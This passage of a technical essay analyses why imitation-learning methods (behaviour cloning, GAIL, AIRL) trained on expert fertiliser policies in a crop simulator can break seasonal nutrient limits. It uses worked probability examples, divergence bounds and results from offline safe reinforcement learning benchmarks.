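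Even the policies with both measurements caused some runoff, which Solow and colleagues take as evidence that full information does not guarantee compliance. But these policies may not have had full information. Solow and colleagues treat a variable called TOTN as the amount of fertiliser on the surface, while the simulator's documentation defines it as the total nitrogen applied so far (WOFOST-Gym). That total still includes a dose from two months earlier, long after it has soaked into the ground. If the documentation is right, no policy in this test was given the amount of fertiliser on the surface. The policies may also have lacked a weather forecast. The simulator can supply one for several days ahead (WOFOST-Gym), which would help a policy avoid fertilising just before rain, but Solow and colleagues do not mention using it.

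The barley expert had an easier limit to keep because rain could not cause a violation. Its record of zero violation-days is credible, but it covers only 15 seasons, and training may not have removed every rare mistake.

### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have repeated the barley imitation test since 2025. The nearest later work consists of two studies on different questions. Gui and colleagues (2026) reused the simulator to study whether language models trained by reinforcement learning could cope with new crops, weather and sets of measurements. Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) constrained a fertiliser policy that learns by trial and error, with no expert to copy, in *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*.

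A repeat would need several training runs for each imitator, a few hundred test seasons, and a count of the violations in the demonstrations, but no new methods and little computing. That count matters most for BC, because a BC policy that exceeds the limit after learning from demonstrations without violations has a different fault from one that learned from an expert's occasional violations.

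## Violations copied from the expert and violations the learner adds

A learner can break a nutrient limit in two ways. It commits a *copied violation* when it reproduces one from the expert's demonstrations, and an *added violation* when it breaks a limit that the expert kept. Cleaner demonstrations can remove copied violations but may not affect added ones, so the remedies differ.

| | Learner complies | Learner breaks the limit |
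|---|---|---|
| **Expert complies** | The learner kept the limit along with the rest of the behaviour | Added violations |
| **Expert breaks the limit** | The learner dropped the expert's violations | Copied violations, added violations or both |

A learner can avoid its expert's violations without knowing the limit. Suppose an expert stops at 20 kg in nine seasons out of ten and applies one more dose in the tenth. A learner that always takes the expert's most common action will stop at 20 kg every season.

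When the expert and the learner both break the limit, we can rarely tell whether the learner copied or added the violation in a particular season, so we have to compare rates. If the expert exceeds the limit in 10% of seasons and the learner in 27%, on the same fields and in the same range of weather, at least 17 of the learner's 27 percentage points are violations it added. Equal rates don't prove that the learner copied every violation, since the expert might exceed the potassium limit and the learner the nitrogen limit.

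The barley expert had no recorded violations, so the learners added all of theirs unless the demonstrations contained unreported violations. Copying unreported violations could explain all of BC's violations but not most of AIRL's, because AIRL exceeded the limit far more often than the expert plausibly did.

### How far the two violation rates can differ

Let P_E be the probability distribution over whole seasons when the expert is in charge, and P_L the same for the learner. A season here means the complete record of weather, observations and actions. The *total variation distance* between the distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event A:

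TV(P_L, P_E) = max |P_L(A) − P_E(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no seasons in common. Breaking the limit is an event, because the record of a season settles whether it happened. If V stands for that event, its gap can't be larger than the largest gap, so

|P_L(V) − P_E(V)| ≤ TV(P_L, P_E).

If the expert exceeds the nutrient limit in 10% of seasons and the distance between the learner and the expert is 0.05, the learner will exceed the limit in between 5% and 15% of seasons.

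For an expert that never breaks the limit, another measure often gives a tighter bound. The *squared Hellinger distance* adds up a difference for every possible season s:

D² = Σ (√P_L(s) − √P_E(s))²

Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the sum. This version, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use, has no such factor and runs from 0 to 2. Every season that breaks the limit has P_E(s) = 0, so it contributes exactly P_L(s) to the sum. Together these seasons contribute P_L(V), and the remaining terms cannot be negative. Therefore

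P_L(V) ≤ D².

(If the squared distance were defined with the factor of ½, the bound would be twice the squared distance.) The Hellinger bound can be much tighter than the total variation bound, because total variation can be nearly as large as D. If D² is 0.01, total variation could be about 0.1, which would allow violations in 10% of seasons, while the Hellinger bound allows them in only 1%.

This bound requires an expert with no violations at all. Sorting seasons into two groups, over the limit and within it, cannot increase the Hellinger distance, which gives a more general version:

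√P_L(V) ≤ √P_E(V) + D

If the expert goes over in 1% of seasons and D² is again 0.01, the learner could go over in 4%.

Foster and colleagues also prove a result about how small D² becomes with more data. Suppose behaviour cloning chooses from N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

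D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n.

For a compliant expert, the right-hand side is therefore also a ceiling on the learner's violation rate. With a million candidate policies, 100 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the ceiling is 34%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 3,400 demonstrations. With only 100 demonstrations, the formula is useless for a neural network, because the ceiling passes 100% at roughly 3 × 10²⁰ candidates and three 32-bit weights can encode more than that. For some continuous families of policies, Foster and colleagues replace the number of candidates with the number of parameters, but even a small network usually has thousands of parameters.

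A learner can be far from the expert in total variation distance and never break the limit. For example, a learner that never applies any fertiliser is as far as possible from an expert that always applies some. A learner's averages can also be similar to the expert's when the distance is not small. BC's averages almost matched the barley expert's, but if BC's true violation rate were 27% and the expert's were zero, the distance between them would be at least 0.27.

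### An exact copy and a blended one

Suppose an expert breaks the limit in one season out of ten, and a learner copies it exactly. Both distances are zero, so the learner breaks the limit equally often. All of these violations are copied, and with more demonstrations the learner would only reproduce the same rate more precisely. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, point out that ordinary offline imitation, which learns from recordings alone, implicitly assumes that the demonstrations are safe. Their method also needs some recordings marked as undesirable.

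The learner can add violations even when every demonstration complies. For example, suppose two experts each supply half of the demonstrations and both keep to a 20 kg limit, but one applies the full 20 kg early in the season and the other applies it late. The learner sees the date but not the total applied so far. On either date, half of the demonstrations contain a dose, so the learner applies 20 kg with probability ½, whether or not it has already applied a dose. In a quarter of seasons, on average, it applies both doses and reaches 40 kg.

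| Early dose | Late dose | Season's total | Share of demonstrations | Share of the learner's seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 20 kg | 50% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 20 kg | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 40 kg | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 0 kg | 0% | 25% |

A quarter of the learner's seasons reach 40 kg, twice the limit, although its average is 20 kg, the same as the experts'. The total variation distance is 0.5 and D² is about 0.59, so both inequalities hold. They are loose because half of the seasons the learner added contain no fertiliser, which is bad for the crop but does not violate the limit.

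More demonstrations would not help this learner. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, because no policy based on the date alone can reproduce the two experts' seasons. Adding the running total to the learner's inputs would solve the problem, because on the late date the demonstrations always include a dose if nothing has been applied and never include one if 20 kg has. The barley learners could observe their totals and had only one expert to copy, so this kind of blending can't explain their violations.

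Mixed data can produce both kinds of violation. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) analyses a task in which a single risky action breaks the limit and the learner cannot see its past actions. In the paper's simulation, an expert that is always safe supplies 20% of the runs, and the rest come from a policy that takes the safe action with probability 0.7 at each step. The safe action therefore makes up 76% of the actions in the data, and the learner takes it with probability 0.76 at each step, independently of its other steps. Over ten steps, about 22% of the demonstrations are free of risky actions, but only 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, of the learner's runs are. The learner breaks the limit in 94% of its runs, compared with 78% in the data, so it adds at least 16 percentage points of violations.

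### Discarding the seasons that broke the limit

Deleting the demonstrations that break a limit prevents copied violations if the limit is on inputs. With every season above 20 kg gone, each remaining season is a series of doses that a policy could repeat in any weather. A learner that sees its running total and copies those doses exactly will comply.

A learner that does not observe the total will still add violations. The policy in the earlier example applies 2 kg on each of 100 days with probability 0.08 and exceeds 20 kg in 17.6% of seasons. Deleting those seasons lowers the average from 8 doses per season to 7.1. A learner that has no record of its past doses then applies 2 kg with probability 0.071 each day and still exceeds the limit in about 10% of seasons, so the filter removes less than half of the violations.

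Filtering can also leave gaps in the training data. If an expert goes over the limit mainly on poor soils, deleting those seasons removes most of the examples of managing poor soils, and the learner has to extrapolate there.

Limits that depend on the weather are harder to enforce by deleting the recorded seasons that contain violations. Suppose an expert always fertilises on a day with a 30% chance of rain the next day, and rain causes prohibited runoff. Deleting the seasons with runoff leaves the 70% that stayed dry, but the expert made the same decision in those seasons. The learner copies that decision and causes runoff in 30% of its own seasons. These are copied violations, even though the filtered recordings contain none, because the expert's practice causes them at the same rate.

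The filter works slightly better if the data also include a careful expert who never causes runoff. If each expert supplies half of the seasons, deletion reduces the careless expert's share to 41%. A learner that follows the two practices in those proportions would cause runoff in 12% of seasons instead of 15%. Judging each expert on many seasons, then keeping or discarding all of that expert's recordings, would be better.

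### Cloning demonstrations that contain violations

The barley study did not vary the number of violations in its demonstrations. The closest evidence comes from offline safe reinforcement learning, which trains policies from recordings, without new trials, and tries to keep their costs within a budget. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) published recordings for 38 simulated tasks in which robots and cars accumulate cost through unsafe behaviour. They trained many policies under different cost limits to obtain runs with a wide spread of costs, then pooled the recordings and removed near-duplicates, leaving more than 75,000 runs.

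The baselines were two versions of behaviour cloning. BC-All copies every run in the data, while BC-Safe copies only the runs that stayed within the budget. Each version was tested at three budgets per task, with three training runs and 20 test episodes. In the results below, a cost of 1 means the average cost equals the budget, and rewards are scaled using the lowest and highest rewards in the data.

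| Task family | Tasks | Cost, BC-All | Cost, BC-Safe | Reward, BC-All | Reward, BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (robot navigation and running) | 21 | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletSafetyGym (shorter robot tasks) | 8 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Filtering cut the average cost by roughly three-quarters in every family, so most of BC-All's excess cost was probably copied. It also lowered the reward, by more than half in the driving tasks. Liu and colleagues write that BC-Safe stayed below the threshold on all tasks, but in their full results it was above the threshold on seven of the 38, compared with 31 for BC-All.

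Researchers still use the benchmark, which is more than three years old. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all 38 tasks, and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes BC-Safe as a baseline with a strict budget of 5. The standard test is still an expected-cost constraint, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) acknowledges about its own results.

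Haroon and Fleming's rerun is the most informative because they also examined single episodes. On 15 of the tasks, BC-All's average cost was within budget on two and BC-Safe's on twelve. Pooling the tasks, they calculated with 90% confidence that BC-All exceeds the budget in at most 62.7% of episodes and BC-Safe in at most 24.3%. These upper limits are based on 1,500 and 7,500 episodes, so the observed shares must have been close to them. BC-Safe therefore went over budget in nearly a quarter of its episodes, although it learned only from runs that stayed within budget. On one navigation task, its average cost was 16.4 against a budget of 25, which passes comfortably by the usual standard, but the upper limit on its share of episodes over budget was 25%.

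The learner may have copied some of these violations rather than added them. In some navigation tasks the hazards move between episodes, so the filter may have kept risky runs that happened to have an easy layout, as with the dry seasons in the runoff example. Liu and colleagues also introduced a related fault into the data by relabelling up to 10% of high-cost runs as "lucky" runs with low cost and high reward. Several methods then had lower reward and higher cost.

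BC-Safe learns from fewer runs than BC-All, which could itself affect its behaviour. To check this, Haroon and Fleming cloned random selections of the same size, and the resulting policies went over budget on 14 of the 15 tasks. The choice of runs therefore matters much more than their number. Selecting the runs with the highest reward was worse still, with average costs over budget on all 15 tasks. Using a grower's best-yielding seasons as demonstrations could cause the same problem if those seasons used the most fertiliser.

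The results also depend on whether the filter removes whole runs or parts of them. When Haroon and Fleming cloned safe segments instead of safe runs, the average cost was within budget on only two tasks. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, which cutting runs into pieces breaks up. Similarly, under a seasonal fertiliser limit, deleting only the days after the total passes 20 kg would keep the build-up to a violation but remove the outcome.

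One of Haroon and Fleming's tasks was a simulated running robot with a cost budget of 20. The full set of recordings had an average cost of 115, and a clone trained on it had a cost of 106, so the clone largely reproduced the violations in its data. Cloning only the runs within budget brought the cost down to 3. But when they cloned the runs with the lowest reward, which had an average cost of 40, the clone's cost was 109, most of which it added itself. They attribute this to the low-reward runs being too incoherent for a clone to reproduce either their rewards or their costs.

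The opposite happened on a task with a simulated car. More than half of the recorded runs were over the budget of 10, but a clone trained on all of them had an average cost of 0.7. The clone did not reproduce the experts' violations, perhaps because it averaged their actions. Filtering was unnecessary on this task, but nobody could have known that from the recordings alone.

Where BC-Safe's average cost exceeded the budget, Haroon and Fleming blame cloning errors and the filter's cut-off, which accepts any run up to the budget. If a run barely complied, a small error in copying it is enough to exceed the budget. Their own filter, which ranks runs by how safe they appear, gave a lower cost than BC-Safe on nine of the eleven tasks where both were within budget. A stricter cut-off might help with fertiliser too, such as keeping only seasons with at most 16 kg of each nutrient when the limit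 is 20 kg. But the expert in the barley data averaged 16.5 kg of nitrogen, so this rule would probably discard about half of the demonstrations.

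## Why behaviour cloning breaks a limit its expert kept

Behaviour cloning can add violations even when every demonstration complies. It trains a policy to agree with the expert on all recorded days, and the limit affects only some of them. Given n demonstrations of T steps each, BC looks for the policy π with the smallest *log loss*:

L(π) = − Σᵢ Σₜ ln π(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ)

Here oᵢₜ is the observation on day t of season i, and aᵢₜ is the action the expert took. A day adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, 0.105 if it gives 0.9, and 0.693 if it gives 0.5. The formula contains no yield, cost or limit.

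### A small chance of a stray dose every day

The policy's neural network calculates a score zₐ for each action, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | o) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

An exponential is never zero, so every action keeps some probability, including a dose of nitrogen when the total is already 20 kg. Suppose a copy gives an extra dose a probability of 0.3% on each day at the limit, and a season has 100 such days. The chance of at least one violation is

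1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

That is close to the 27% of seasons inferred for BC in barley. The average would be 0.30 violation-days per season, and BC's was 0.33. The 27% is based on only four seasons, so the agreement does not prove that stray doses were the cause. The barley copy also probably spent far fewer than 100 days at the limit in most seasons, so it would have needed a higher daily rate to match.

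A 0.3% probability of a stray dose corresponds to a score 5.8 below that of doing nothing. Reducing the share of seasons with a violation to 1% would require a gap of 9.2, and no finite gap would reduce that share to zero. Training widens the gap ever more slowly. Once the copy gives the right action a probability of 99.7%, that day adds only 0.003 to the loss, so training has little left to reduce there. With plain gradient descent acting directly on the scores, reducing the probability of a stray dose from 0.3% to 0.01% takes roughly 30 times as many steps as reaching 0.3% did.

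The user can prevent such accidents by having the copy always take its most likely action instead of drawing one at random. The copy then never gives a dose that has a probability of 0.3%. Solow and colleagues do not say which of the two methods they used.

A copy that always takes its most likely action may never fertilise. If the expert varies its timing and applies a dose with probability 10% on each of many similar days, doing nothing is the most likely action on all of them. BC's nutrient averages in barley almost equalled the expert's, so if BC took its most likely actions, the expert's doses must have been fairly predictable from the observations. Taking the most likely action can also repeat an error more often. If a copy wrongly gives an extra dose a 51% probability in some kind of season, it applies that dose in all of those seasons, rather than in about half of them as it would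 when drawing actions at random.

### A forbidden dose costs no more than any other mistake

Log loss depends only on the probability the copy gives to the action the expert took. If the expert did nothing and the copy gives doing nothing a probability of 90%, the loss is the same whether the other 10% goes to harmless watering or to adding nitrogen above the limit.

Training can therefore favour a policy that breaks the limit over one that keeps it. Suppose a season has 100 days before the nitrogen limit is reached and 50 days after. Two copies of the expert make slightly different mistakes. Their only mistakes before the limit is reached are small, harmless doses of water, and their only mistakes once it is reached are extra doses of nitrogen.

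| Copy | Daily chance of a mistake before the limit | Daily chance of a mistake at the limit | Log loss per season | Seasons over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 2.02 | 0% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 1.51 | 39% |

BC would choose copy B, which is the better imitation on average.

Tao and colleagues trained their maize copy with squared error instead, which depends on the size of a mistake but not its direction. Applying 40 kg too much adds as much to the loss as applying 40 kg too little, but only applying too much can break a cap.

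### Few examples of stopping at the limit

The barley expert averaged 16.5 kg of nitrogen, and at most seven of its 15 test seasons can have reached the 20 kg limit. If eight or more had ended at exactly 20 kg, the others would have had to be so low that the standard deviation would exceed the published 3.3 kg. Possibly no season reached the nitrogen limit. At most four seasons can have reached the potassium limit, and phosphorus never came close to its limit.

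If the demonstrations were similar, BC had limited evidence of what the expert does at 20 kg. Suppose 25 of the 100 demonstration seasons reached the limit with 40 days left. That gives 1,000 days on which the expert could have applied more and did not. With 95% confidence, 1,000 days without a dose rule out only a daily chance of dosing above about 0.3%. As shown above, that rate broke the limit in 26% of seasons. Ruling out a rate high enough to cause violations in 1% of seasons would take about 30,000 such days. A network may do better than this because it also learns from similar days just below the limit.

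The copy may also learn the wrong rule from the expert's examples. The expert presumably stops fertilising at some stage of the crop's development, however much it has applied, because late doses add little to the harvest. The copy can then act correctly on most days at the limit by stopping at the same stage, without using the running total. This fails in a season when the total reaches the 20 kg limit early, while the crop is still at a stage when the expert usually fertilises.

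### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Demonstrations from a compliant expert contain no day with a total above the limit. Once a cloned policy exceeds the limit, it has to extrapolate, because its training data do not cover that situation.

This is a case of *compounding error*, the classic objection to behaviour cloning. A copy's actions change what it observes later, so one mistake can take it to states where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the copy makes mistakes at an average rate of ε on the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

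J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. The reasoning is simple. The chance that the first mistake happens on a particular day is at most the error rate for that day, and these rates add up to Tε over the season. After the first mistake, up to T days can go wrong, which gives T × Tε.

If the expert has no violation-days, an error rate of 0.3% over a 150-day season allows up to 67 violation-days on average. Some problems do show quadratic growth, so no general proof can improve on this bound.

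The share of seasons with a violation cannot grow that fast. If the expert always takes the same action for the same observation, the copy complies with the limit until its first mistake, because up to then its season is one the expert could have had. The share is therefore at most Tε, or 45% in this example. Compounding determines how bad a season gets after the first mistake.

In barley, going over the limit seems to have led to few further mistakes. BC's five violation-days were spread over four seasons, whereas compounding mistakes would have produced long runs of violations. A network that has learned to apply nothing at 20 kg may well apply nothing at 22 kg. Mistakes earlier in the season could still have contributed to the violations by taking BC to the limit sooner than the expert ever reached it.

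The number of demonstrations affects how much compounding errors matter. In the robot tasks of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), they played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. The barley copies also had 100, but a robot task and a growing season are too different for the same number to apply to both.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

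1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data, and repeat from step 2.

With DAgger, the copy gradually collects the right answers for the situations its own mistakes create. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. Ross and colleagues also proved that, with enough rounds, the extra cost is about uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. For violation-days, u is 1 as long as the expert applies nothing whenever it is over the limit.

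DAgger would suit the barley problem because the expert is a program that can choose doses for any number of fields with little computation, whereas a human grower would have to judge thousands of hypothetical fields. The method would supply examples at and above the limit, which compliant demonstrations lack. It would not stop a softmax policy from giving every dose some probability, or penalise a forbidden dose more than any other mistake.

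### A guarantee that does not depend on the length of the season

For more than a decade, researchers generally took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning was unsuitable for long tasks. The log-loss guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 is much better. The probability of a complete season is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the probabilities of the weather and the crop's response. The weather and crop probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising log loss picks the policy under which the recorded seasons, taken whole, are most probable. Each demonstration counts as one sample of a whole season, however many days it has.

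The resulting bound, 2 ln(N/δ)/n, does not contain T, so the 34% ceiling on violations for a million candidate policies and 100 demonstrations applies to a season of any length. The number of candidates matters less than the number of demonstrations, since a billion candidates would raise the ceiling only to 47%.

The two bounds are compatible because Ross and Bagnell treat the daily error rate as given. With a fixed number of demonstrations, however, longer seasons provide more recorded days to learn from, so the daily error rate can fall if the same rule applies all season. If the learner has to fit a separate rule for each day, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the season. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, note that quadratic growth is unavoidable when a learner has to fit every state separately.

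Cao and Xie also restate the guarantee in terms of lost reward. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state, but only in proportion to 1/√n for an expert that acts partly at random. Violations shrink at the faster 1/n rate for both kinds of expert, provided that the expert never breaks the limit.

The guarantee has four main assumptions, and the barley experiment may not meet any of them exactly:

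- **The expert's policy is one of the candidates.** The barley expert and BC had the same measurements, but Solow and colleagues took the two programs from different software libraries, so their networks may differ in size or structure. BC could probably get very close to the expert, if not match it exactly.
- **Training finds the candidate with the lowest log loss.** Neural-network training usually finds a good policy, without any assurance that it is the best one.
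- **The test seasons resemble the demonstrations.** A copy trained on wet years has no guarantee in dry ones.
- **The expert never breaks the limit.** A PPO policy with a fixed list of actions normally uses a softmax too. If the expert drew its actions at random, it had some chance of a stray dose itself, and only an expert that takes its most likely action can have a chance of exactly zero. If the expert went over in 1% of seasons, the 34% ceiling would become 46%.

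The expert's random actions cause a further problem if the user wants to copy the policy without them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that observes a noisy expert but tries to match its noise-free policy. If noise replaces a share η of the actions, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ⁺², where T is the number of days. Over 150 days, 1% noise multiplies the requirement by about 5, and 5% noise by about 2,400. With 5% noise, only about one season in 2,200 contains no random actions.

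Their solution resembles DAgger. The learner acts, and the noisy expert gives its own choice in each state the learner reaches. The number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the season's length. In tests on language models and arithmetic problems, this method did much better than cloning when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it was not. For barley, the result matters only if the recordings included random exploration, which Solow and colleagues do not mention.

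### Doses on a continuous scale

The Foster guarantee is of little use when a deterministic expert can apply any amount, such as 3.217 kg. A copy that applies 3.218 kg has taken a different action, so by the Hellinger distance the two policies are as different as they can be. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this is more than a technicality. It constructs problems in which the environment is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic copy makes exponentially larger errors in use than on the expert's own data.

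The errors grow because the copy reacts to its own deviations. If each day's reaction made the deviation 5% larger, an error of 0.01 kg would become about 15 kg after 150 days.

A fertiliser total is unlikely to behave this way. Errors in dose add up instead of multiplying, so 150 errors of 0.01 kg come to at most 1.5 kg, and a policy that observes its total can correct them. But even a tiny excess breaks a hard limit. If a continuous expert always finishes exactly at the 20 kg limit and its copy is equally likely to end slightly above or below it, the copy breaks the limit in half of its seasons.

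*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies from robotics. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between, so it cannot overreact to its own errors. This works when the environment is stable by itself. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports the same reduction in compounding error for a policy that acts at every step but relies on old observations. Both approaches are risky under a seasonal cap, because a policy whose running total is five days out of date can apply several more doses after reaching the limit.

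The other remedy, *noise injection*, suits a cap better. Researchers disturb the expert's actions during recording, so the data include examples of the expert recovering. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly question the expert. For fertiliser, random extra doses would take the expert to the limit more often and sometimes past it. BC would then have examples of what to do there, provided the recording kept the expert's intended action rather than the random one.

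Dividing a continuous scale into fixed doses can also prevent exponential growth. Cao and Xie prove this for stable environments and policies that act similarly in similar states. An expert that keeps a hard limit does not meet the second condition near the limit, because it may apply a dose at 18 kg but not at 20 kg. The barley policies already chose from fixed doses, so the exponential results do not explain BC's violations.

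### Copying an expert that has more measurements

Cloning can also fail when the expert uses information that the copy lacks. Tao and colleagues tested this by cloning maize experts that received 28 variables into policies that received only twelve. They ran the experiment with two reward functions in Florida and two in Zaragoza, Spain. All four copies applied exactly as much nitrogen as their experts, but three used between 2% and 15% more water, and none used less.

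The copies could observe the total nitrogen applied so far but not the total water, which fits this pattern. But this is weak evidence that the missing total caused the excess, because the expert's 28 variables did not include total water either. The copies also had more chances to make mistakes with water. In Zaragoza, the experts applied nitrogen at most six times and watered at least 14 times.

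The training method could also have made the copies apply more water than the expert. Tao and colleagues trained them to predict an amount, then rounded it to the nearest allowed dose, in steps of 6 litres per square metre. Suppose five days look alike to the copy, and the expert applies 24 litres on one of them and none on the other four. The copy minimises squared error by predicting the average, 4.8 litres, which rounds to 6. It then applies 30 litres over the five days, compared with the expert's 24.

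These tests probably understate the harm from removing a running total. Each location had weather from a single year, 1982 in Florida and 1995 in Zaragoza, and the date was one of the twelve variables. When Tao and colleagues added slight errors to the soil-moisture readings and ran the Florida copy 400 times, it earned exactly the same profit each time. With so little variation, a copy could learn the right dose for each date without using the total.

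Under a cap and with varied weather, the date would not be enough. Suppose that, 30 days before the end of the season, a compliant expert has used its whole allowance in half of the seasons and applies nothing more. In the other half, it still applies a small dose on 4% of days. A copy without the total can't tell these seasons apart, so it learns to apply a dose on about 2% of days in both. In a season when it has already reached the limit, its chance of going over is

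1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

As with the two blended experts earlier, more demonstrations would not help. Neither would DAgger, because the expert would give different answers for observations that the copy cannot tell apart. The copy's observations must include its past doses. Tao and colleagues mention giving a policy its history as an alternative to imitation, and expect it to take much more work. For a cap on inputs, though, the only history the policy needs is a running sum of its doses, which any controller can keep.

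### Why cloning still came closest in barley

The barley experiment avoided several of these difficulties because BC had the running totals, a single expert to copy and a short list of fixed doses. The expert applied about 37 kg of fertiliser in an average season, in doses of at least 2 kg. That is at most 19 doses, so on most days the right amount was none.

BC also received the expert's action for every recorded day. If a barley season has about 150 steps, like the maize season that Solow and colleagues timed, 100 demonstrations contain about 15,000 expert actions. GAIL and AIRL don't train their policies directly on those actions, so the policies have to find good actions by trial and error, using a reward that changes as the classifier learns.

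This direct training can produce a very accurate copy that still breaks a hard limit. At 150 steps a season, BC made about 2,250 decisions in its 15 test seasons. Only five of them, about 0.2%, were violations, but they put four seasons over the limit.

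## How GAIL and AIRL learn, and why they break the limit

In barley, GAIL and AIRL both did worse than BC, even though practice in the simulator should protect them from the compounding errors that affect BC. During practice, the learner experiences the states its own mistakes lead to.

### Comparing how often each decision occurs

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often it visits each pair of state and action. For a season of T decisions, one version is

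ρ(s, a) = (1/T) Σₜ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

If a policy applies 2 kg of nitrogen in a particular state on 3 of every 1,000 decisions, that state-action pair has an occupancy of 0.003. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) use a version of this measure that has no fixed end date and gives later decisions less weight. In their setting, no two policies share an occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's exactly has copied the expert's policy.

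A perfect match also rules out violations, as long as the state includes each nutrient's running total. Let F be the set of forbidden decisions, meaning any dose of a nutrient whose total has already reached the limit. An expert that never breaks the limit has ρ_E(F) = 0, so a learner with the same occupancy measure has ρ_L(F) = 0. The learner averages T × ρ_L(F) violation-days per season, so if it has any, the match is imperfect.

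A tiny mismatch with the expert is enough to break the limit, though. In a season of 100 decisions, GAIL's 0.67 violation-days would be only 0.67% of its occupancy, and the rest could match an expert's behaviour exactly.

The barley policies observe only a few of the simulator's quantities, so a match on those does not prove that two policies would produce the same seasons. It would still rule out violations, because those quantities include the running totals. Without the totals, even a perfect match does not rule out violations. The earlier learner, which observed only the date and blended an early-dosing expert with a late-dosing one, has exactly the same occupancy of dates and doses as the two experts together. GAIL would therefore have nothing to correct, even though a quarter of the learner's seasons would reach twice the limit.

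Ho and Ermon explain that matching occupancies exactly is impractical because a finite set of recordings leaves most pairs of state and action with an occupancy of zero. An exact match would stop the learner from ever doing anything absent from the recordings. Enforcing a hard limit requires that strictness for forbidden doses, but an exact match would also ban harmless decisions, such as watering on a day slightly drier than any recorded. GAIL therefore uses a neural network to compare the learner's decisions approximately with the recorded ones.

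### One round of GAIL

The barley study used an open-source library that Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, describe. In the library's version, GAIL repeats these steps:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator and produces a batch of decisions.
2. The classifier, usually called the *discriminator*, trains on this batch and on a sample of the expert's decisions. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a decision came from the expert.
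3. The program gives each of the learner's decisions a reward of −ln(1 − D).
4. PPO adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

Ho and Ermon used TRPO, an older algorithm that also keeps each change to the policy small. They defined D the other way round, as the probability that a decision came from the learner, but the method is the same.

The best possible classifier follows from the two occupancies. For each pair (s, a), training maximises ρ_E ln D + ρ_L ln(1 − D), and the maximum is at

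D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_L).

With this classifier, the sum over all pairs equals D_JS − 2 ln 2, where D_JS is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two occupancy measures:

D_JS = Σ ρ_L ln(ρ_L / m) + Σ ρ_E ln(ρ_E / m), with m = (ρ_L + ρ_E) / 2

It is 0 when the two are identical and 2 ln 2, about 1.39, when they have no decisions in common. GAIL updates its policy to reduce it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) likewise states the aim as minimising this divergence minus a bonus for varied behaviour.

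The formula gives a ceiling on violations. For a forbidden decision ρ_E is zero and m is half of ρ_L, so together the forbidden decisions contribute ρ_L(F) × ln 2. The remaining terms cannot add up to less than zero. Therefore

average violation-days per season ≤ T × D_JS / ln 2.

To guarantee violations in at most 1% of seasons of 150 decisions, training would have to bring the divergence below about 0.00005, roughly one thirty-thousandth of its maximum. GAIL's 0.67 violation-days in a 100-decision season could add as little as about 0.005 to the divergence. Training that reduces the divergence from 1.39 to 0.01 is therefore very successful by the method's own measure but still leaves plenty of room for violations.

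### The price of a forbidden dose

With the best classifier, GAIL's reward equals ln(1 + ρ_E/ρ_L), which gives these values:

| The learner's decision | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert never makes it | 0 | 0 |
| The expert makes it half as often as the learner | 1/3 | 0.41 |
| Both make it equally often | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| The expert makes it twice as often as the learner | 2/3 | 1.10 |

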